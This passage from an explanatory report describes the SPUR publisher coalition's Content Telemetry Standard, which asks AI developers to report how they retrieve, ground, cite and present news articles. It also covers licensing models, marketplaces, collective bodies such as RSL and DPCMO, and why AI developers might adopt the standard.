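SPUR tries to set rules that many publishers and AI developers can use at once, which no contract between two companies could do. Its main product so far is a standard way for an AI developer to report what it does with each article. More than 80 publishers and trade bodies had joined SPUR by October 2026, but no AI developer is publicly known to have adopted the standard.

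### Common rules, separate prices

SPUR writes technical standards and licensing frameworks and leaves licensing to its members. According to the SPUR Coalition's *Frequently asked questions*, SPUR is "not a collective licensing organisation", meaning it doesn't grant licences or collect payments on publishers' behalf. Members keep "full autonomy" over their commercial relationships, so the Guardian can sign with an AI developer without asking the Telegraph. When SPUR launched, Tobitt reported that it wouldn't try to set prices, although it planned to form a view on what publishers should charge for.

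This design keeps SPUR away from the riskiest part of British competition law, which generally prohibits competitors from agreeing prices. If the five publishers all told OpenAI that they wanted at least £5m a year, they could face fines, even though OpenAI is far bigger than any of them. Collective licences can be legal. The best-known examples are in American music, where ASCAP and BMI each license the work of many songwriters at once. But Steptoe's *Hot issues at the intersection of AI antitrust and intellectual property* warns that similar pools for AI would need close attention to avoid allegations of price-fixing. A common format for usage reports is easier to defend, because each publisher still decides what to charge.

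SPUR hasn't publicly given this as its reason. Its FAQ doesn't mention competition law, and the Guardian's Douglas McCabe objected to collective licensing only because he thought it would bring publishers less money. The founders' lawyers may well have raised the legal risk too, but that is a guess.

SPUR also lets publishers share some of the work of keeping scrapers out. Jon Slade complained about the growing expense of this work when he called for a "NATO for news". By August 2026 SPUR had finished its first tests of publishers' defences, according to the Independent Media Association's *SPUR expands global publisher coalition as work accelerates on AI standards*. Some members attack their own websites as a scraper would, to learn which protections work. The Financial Times's licence with OpenAI couldn't help with this, because the scrapers that worry the newspaper belong to companies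 it has no contract with.

### Reporting what happens to an article

SPUR published a draft of its Content Telemetry Standard on 12 June 2026 and version 1.0 on 2 October. Telemetry is data that a system automatically sends about its own activity. David Buttle, who worked on the Financial Times's deal with OpenAI before helping to lead SPUR, told the newsletter writer Ulrike Langer that the early agreements weren't built around usage data.

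The standard defines five events for an AI company to report. The table's descriptions draw on Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* and Tobitt's (2026) *SPUR publishes 'common language' for tracking AI use of publisher content*.

| Event | What the AI company reports | What publishers couldn't see before |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | It took the article from the publisher's site or from a stored copy | How often the company reused a stored copy |
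| Grounded | It gave the article's text to the model to help it answer | Whether an article shaped an answer that never mentioned it |
| Cited | The answer referred to the article | How often the company left out the credit it had promised |
| Presented | The user saw a reference to the article or some of its content | How often ChatGPT showed the Guardian's work, and to how many people |
| Engaged | The user clicked, copied or shared something | How many people saw a link and ignored it |

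Suppose a reader asks a chatbot whether their local supermarket is closing. The chatbot retrieves a stored copy of a Financial Times article, gives it to the model, and shows a short summary with a link. The reader is satisfied and doesn't click. Under the standard, the newspaper would receive records of the first four events, but there would be no fifth record, for a click. Without the standard, it would receive no records, because nobody visited its website.

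The SPUR Coalition's *SPUR Content Telemetry Profile*, a preview of the rules for complying with the standard, requires an AI company to send a separate record of each event, as it happens, to a destination the publisher chooses. The records may pass through an intermediary, which must show each publisher only its own records.

A related project, OpenAttribution, uses the same five events and has published sample records. In one, a model read 4,200 tokens of a headphone review. In another, the answer paraphrased the review, using an 85-token excerpt, and relied on it as a primary source. Numbers like these could help settle what the Guardian and OpenAI meant by "short" and "extended" summaries.

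A publisher can list where to send the reports in a file on its website, but that doesn't oblige anybody to send them, as a licence can. The standard is therefore more useful as a clause in separate deals than as a replacement for them. When the Financial Times next negotiates with an AI developer, it can ask for reports in a format that other publishers also want, which should cost the developer less than building a different system for each newspaper.

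Version 1.0 added images, video and audio to a draft that had concentrated on text. This is especially useful to Sky News, which wanted good terms for its video.

Some gaps in the earlier contracts remain. The five events don't include training, so a publisher still couldn't learn how much its archive had contributed to a model. Prices also stay secret. The Guardian would know how often OpenAI used its articles, but not what OpenAI paid the Financial Times for similar use. Each record refers to a particular piece of content, so the transcripts ChatGPT invented for a Sky News podcast would probably go unreported.

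### Can publishers trust the reports?

The AI company would report most of these events itself, and under many contracts it would also pay for them. A publisher can confirm a crawler's visit from its own server records, but according to Langer, the draft provided no independent check on the other four events. A cryptographic signature would prove who had sent a report, but not that the report was true or that the company had reported everything.

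Buttle accepts this and wants publishers to negotiate the right to audit AI companies. He expects intermediaries to do much of the checking. He compares AI licensing to online advertising, where fraud was once rampant but declined as verification improved.

The comparison is encouraging, but the incentives differ. In advertising, the seller usually gains from an inflated count, and the buyer can refuse to pay until somebody checks it. In AI licensing, the buyer does the counting and gains from a low number. A publisher may have no reason to suspect undercounting, and if it does suspect it, it can only go to court or withhold its articles.

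Abu-Fadel reported that SPUR planned to discuss auditing at its first technical committee meeting on 15 October. Until somebody solves this problem, the reports would be useful for spotting trends, such as a sudden rise in uncredited answers, but would be a weak basis for invoices.

### Paying per crawl or per answer

Publishers could charge each time a crawler fetches an article (pay-per-crawl) or each time an AI product uses the article to produce an answer (pay-per-inference). The two methods can bring publishers very different amounts of money. In this invented example, a publisher charges 1p per crawl or 0.1p per answer, and an AI product fetches each article once and keeps a copy.

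| Article | Answers that use it | Pay-per-crawl | Pay-per-inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket closures | 10,000 | 1p | £10 |
| A village planning dispute | 2 | 1p | 0.2p |

At these prices, pay-per-inference earns more once an article contributes to more than ten answers. The publisher could charge £10 per crawl instead, but it would have to set the price before it knew which articles would be popular. An AI company might pay £10 for the supermarket story but wouldn't fetch the planning dispute at that price. Pay-per-crawl also gives the company a reason to keep its copies for as long as possible.

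Buttle wants publishers to charge for uses instead of visits and, according to Tobitt, compares a use to an advertising impression, or one appearance of an advertisement. He is probably right about popular news. But pay-per-crawl has the practical advantage that the publisher can count the visits itself. Charging by the answer requires something like SPUR's standard and a reason to believe the reports.

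The parties would also have to agree what counts as use. If the supermarket article went into 10,000 answers but users saw its content in only 6,000 of them, the publisher would earn £10 if paid for grounding but £6 if paid for display. Buttle wants to count cases where an AI product both draws on an article and presents it in a way that could replace a visit. This approach links payment to lost readers but, like ProRata's method, gives no credit to an article that only helped the model avoid a mistake.

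### The Microsoft and Amazon marketplaces

This choice matters most in marketplaces, where one company's rules could apply to thousands of sales. When SPUR began, Microsoft was running a pilot marketplace that connected publishers with AI companies. The Information reported that Amazon had told publishing executives it was planning one too, and that publishers were pushing for payments that rise with use.

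The Financial Times can negotiate its own definition of use with OpenAI, but a local newspaper selling through Amazon will probably have to accept whatever definition Amazon offers. Once buyers and sellers have built their systems around one unit of use, it will be hard to change. That is why SPUR wanted to influence these marketplaces early.

Microsoft's marketplace already pays by use, so what Microsoft counts, and who checks it, may matter more there than the danger of pay-per-crawl. Microsoft also puts news in its own AI products, so it could be running the marketplace, buying from it and measuring the use that determines payment. Microsoft sent people to SPUR's feedback event in London, but neither it nor Amazon is known to have committed to the standard.

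### Stronger forms of joint action

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) goes further than SPUR. It began as a file format that lets a website set terms for AI companies, instead of only allowing or blocking their bots. A publisher that uses the format can also join the RSL Collective, which plans to offer AI companies a blanket licence covering all its members' content for a single price. Members could withdraw specific content or opt out of a licence with a particular company.

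A blanket licence would spare AI companies and publishers from negotiating every deal separately, a problem that SPUR's standard leaves largely unsolved. A start-up that wanted wide news coverage could sign one contract instead of hundreds, and a small publisher could sell to companies that would never have approached it. But a single price tends to suit publishers with ordinary material better than those with something scarce, such as the Financial Times's paywalled archive.

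The Guardian is one of the RSL Collective's roughly 1,500 media members, according to the Reuters Institute, although McCabe, speaking for SPUR, rejected collective licensing. These positions may be compatible, since the Guardian could negotiate with OpenAI and Google itself and use the collective's blanket licence for developers too small to be worth a separate contract. The licence wasn't yet active when the Reuters Institute described it, so it had produced no income to compare with the Guardian's own deals.

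A publisher can use SPUR's standard with RSL by making reporting a condition of the licence in its RSL terms and referring there to SPUR's profile for the details.

Danish publishers have gone further by negotiating together through an organisation called DPCMO. It dates from 2021, includes the public broadcaster, and took on AI licensing after ChatGPT appeared. Negotiating together kept OpenAI from signing with one Danish newspaper and weakening the others' bargaining position, but OpenAI did not sign with any of them.

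DPCMO alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI trained on Danish journalism until at least the summer of 2024. The lawsuit is the first against OpenAI by a united group of publishers in Europe. DPCMO also has a case against LinkedIn.

SPUR's members run the risk that an AI developer will make a good offer to one of them and ignore the others, since nothing in SPUR's rules prevents it. The compromise is attractive to publishers that already have deals, such as the Guardian and the Financial Times, which have money from OpenAI and Google. It is less attractive to those that nobody has approached, which get the standard but still have no buyer.

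### Who has joined

SPUR has been much better at recruiting publishers than at recruiting AI developers. The European group Mediahuis became a founding member after the launch. In June, the SPUR Coalition's *SPUR welcomes 30 new members* put the total at 36 publishers and affiliate organisations, among them the French group CMA Media and most of Canada's large news publishers. The Associated Press, whose main business is licensing news, joined as a founding member in July.

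More than 40 others joined in October, including the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI and Perplexity and had a licensing deal with Amazon (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The Straits Times put the new total at more than 80 members in over 20 countries, while *Controlling the Machines* (Sweeting, 2026) counted 76. DMGT joined the board in November.

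These totals are a rough guide to SPUR's weight. *AI doesn't adhere to borders* (Granger, 2026) notes that one new member, the Independent Community News Network, represents 120 small publishers. But associate members pay only a nominal fee, and some join just to show support. Founding members pay more and sit on the board, and the first founders covered all the early costs.

None of the five original founders is publicly known to have signed a new AI licence since February 2026. They may have signed private contracts, but without a public deal, nobody can yet show that SPUR improved a founder's terms.

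### Why would an AI developer agree?

By July, three intermediaries, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, had told SPUR that they planned to build the standard into their products. These intermediaries can report on articles that pass through their own services, but only OpenAI can see what happens inside ChatGPT, and only Google can see what happens inside Gemini.

SPUR had also been talking to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. In October it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft to join an advisory board on licensing. None had confirmed by 5 October, according to Abu-Fadel, and joining wouldn't commit them to the standard. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun introducing their own usage reports. These may give publishers useful data sooner, but each company can decide what to count, which makes the reports harder to compare.

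Madhav Chinnappa, the former Google executive, told the Reuters Institute that collective dealing between publishers and AI companies needs "incentives on both sides". AI companies have little obvious incentive to share usage data, because detailed reports would help publishers ask for more money and could provide evidence for lawsuits.

In the interview with Langer, Buttle answers partly on moral grounds that publishers should know who uses their reporting and decide the terms, because they pay for it. He also makes the commercial argument that AI companies will probably lose access to the most valuable material online if they refuse to report how they use it.

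This could work for new, well-protected articles if enough publishers insisted on it. Sweeting compares SPUR's plan with the DVD. Hollywood studios controlled its encryption, so anyone who wanted to make a player for their films had to accept their rules. He recognises that the comparison is imperfect, because the studios helped to develop the DVD from the start, while AI companies built their products before publishers had any standard to offer. AI companies also have years of copied articles and can get many of the new ones from scraping services.

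Publishers are therefore asking governments to make scraping harder. In October the heads of the Guardian and the Financial Times and the editor of the Daily Telegraph were among those who urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill on bots (Tobitt, 2026, *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*). The bill would make anyone running a bot on British websites declare who they are and why they want the content. That would help publishers turn away bots whose owners won't pay, provided the owners told the truth. Later that month, seven publisher groups backed SPUR's standard and asked EU and Canadian leaders to pledge to monitor AI companies' use of news (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*).

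Buttle expects the biggest push to come from an American court. He told Langer that if a judge ruled that grounding answers in unlicensed articles infringes copyright, the ruling would probably "force a licensing market into existence", because paying would be cheaper than being sued. The Guardian's case against Cohere includes such a claim. A win there could do more to persuade AI developers to adopt SPUR's standard than another 80 members would, while a loss would give them even less reason to adopt it.
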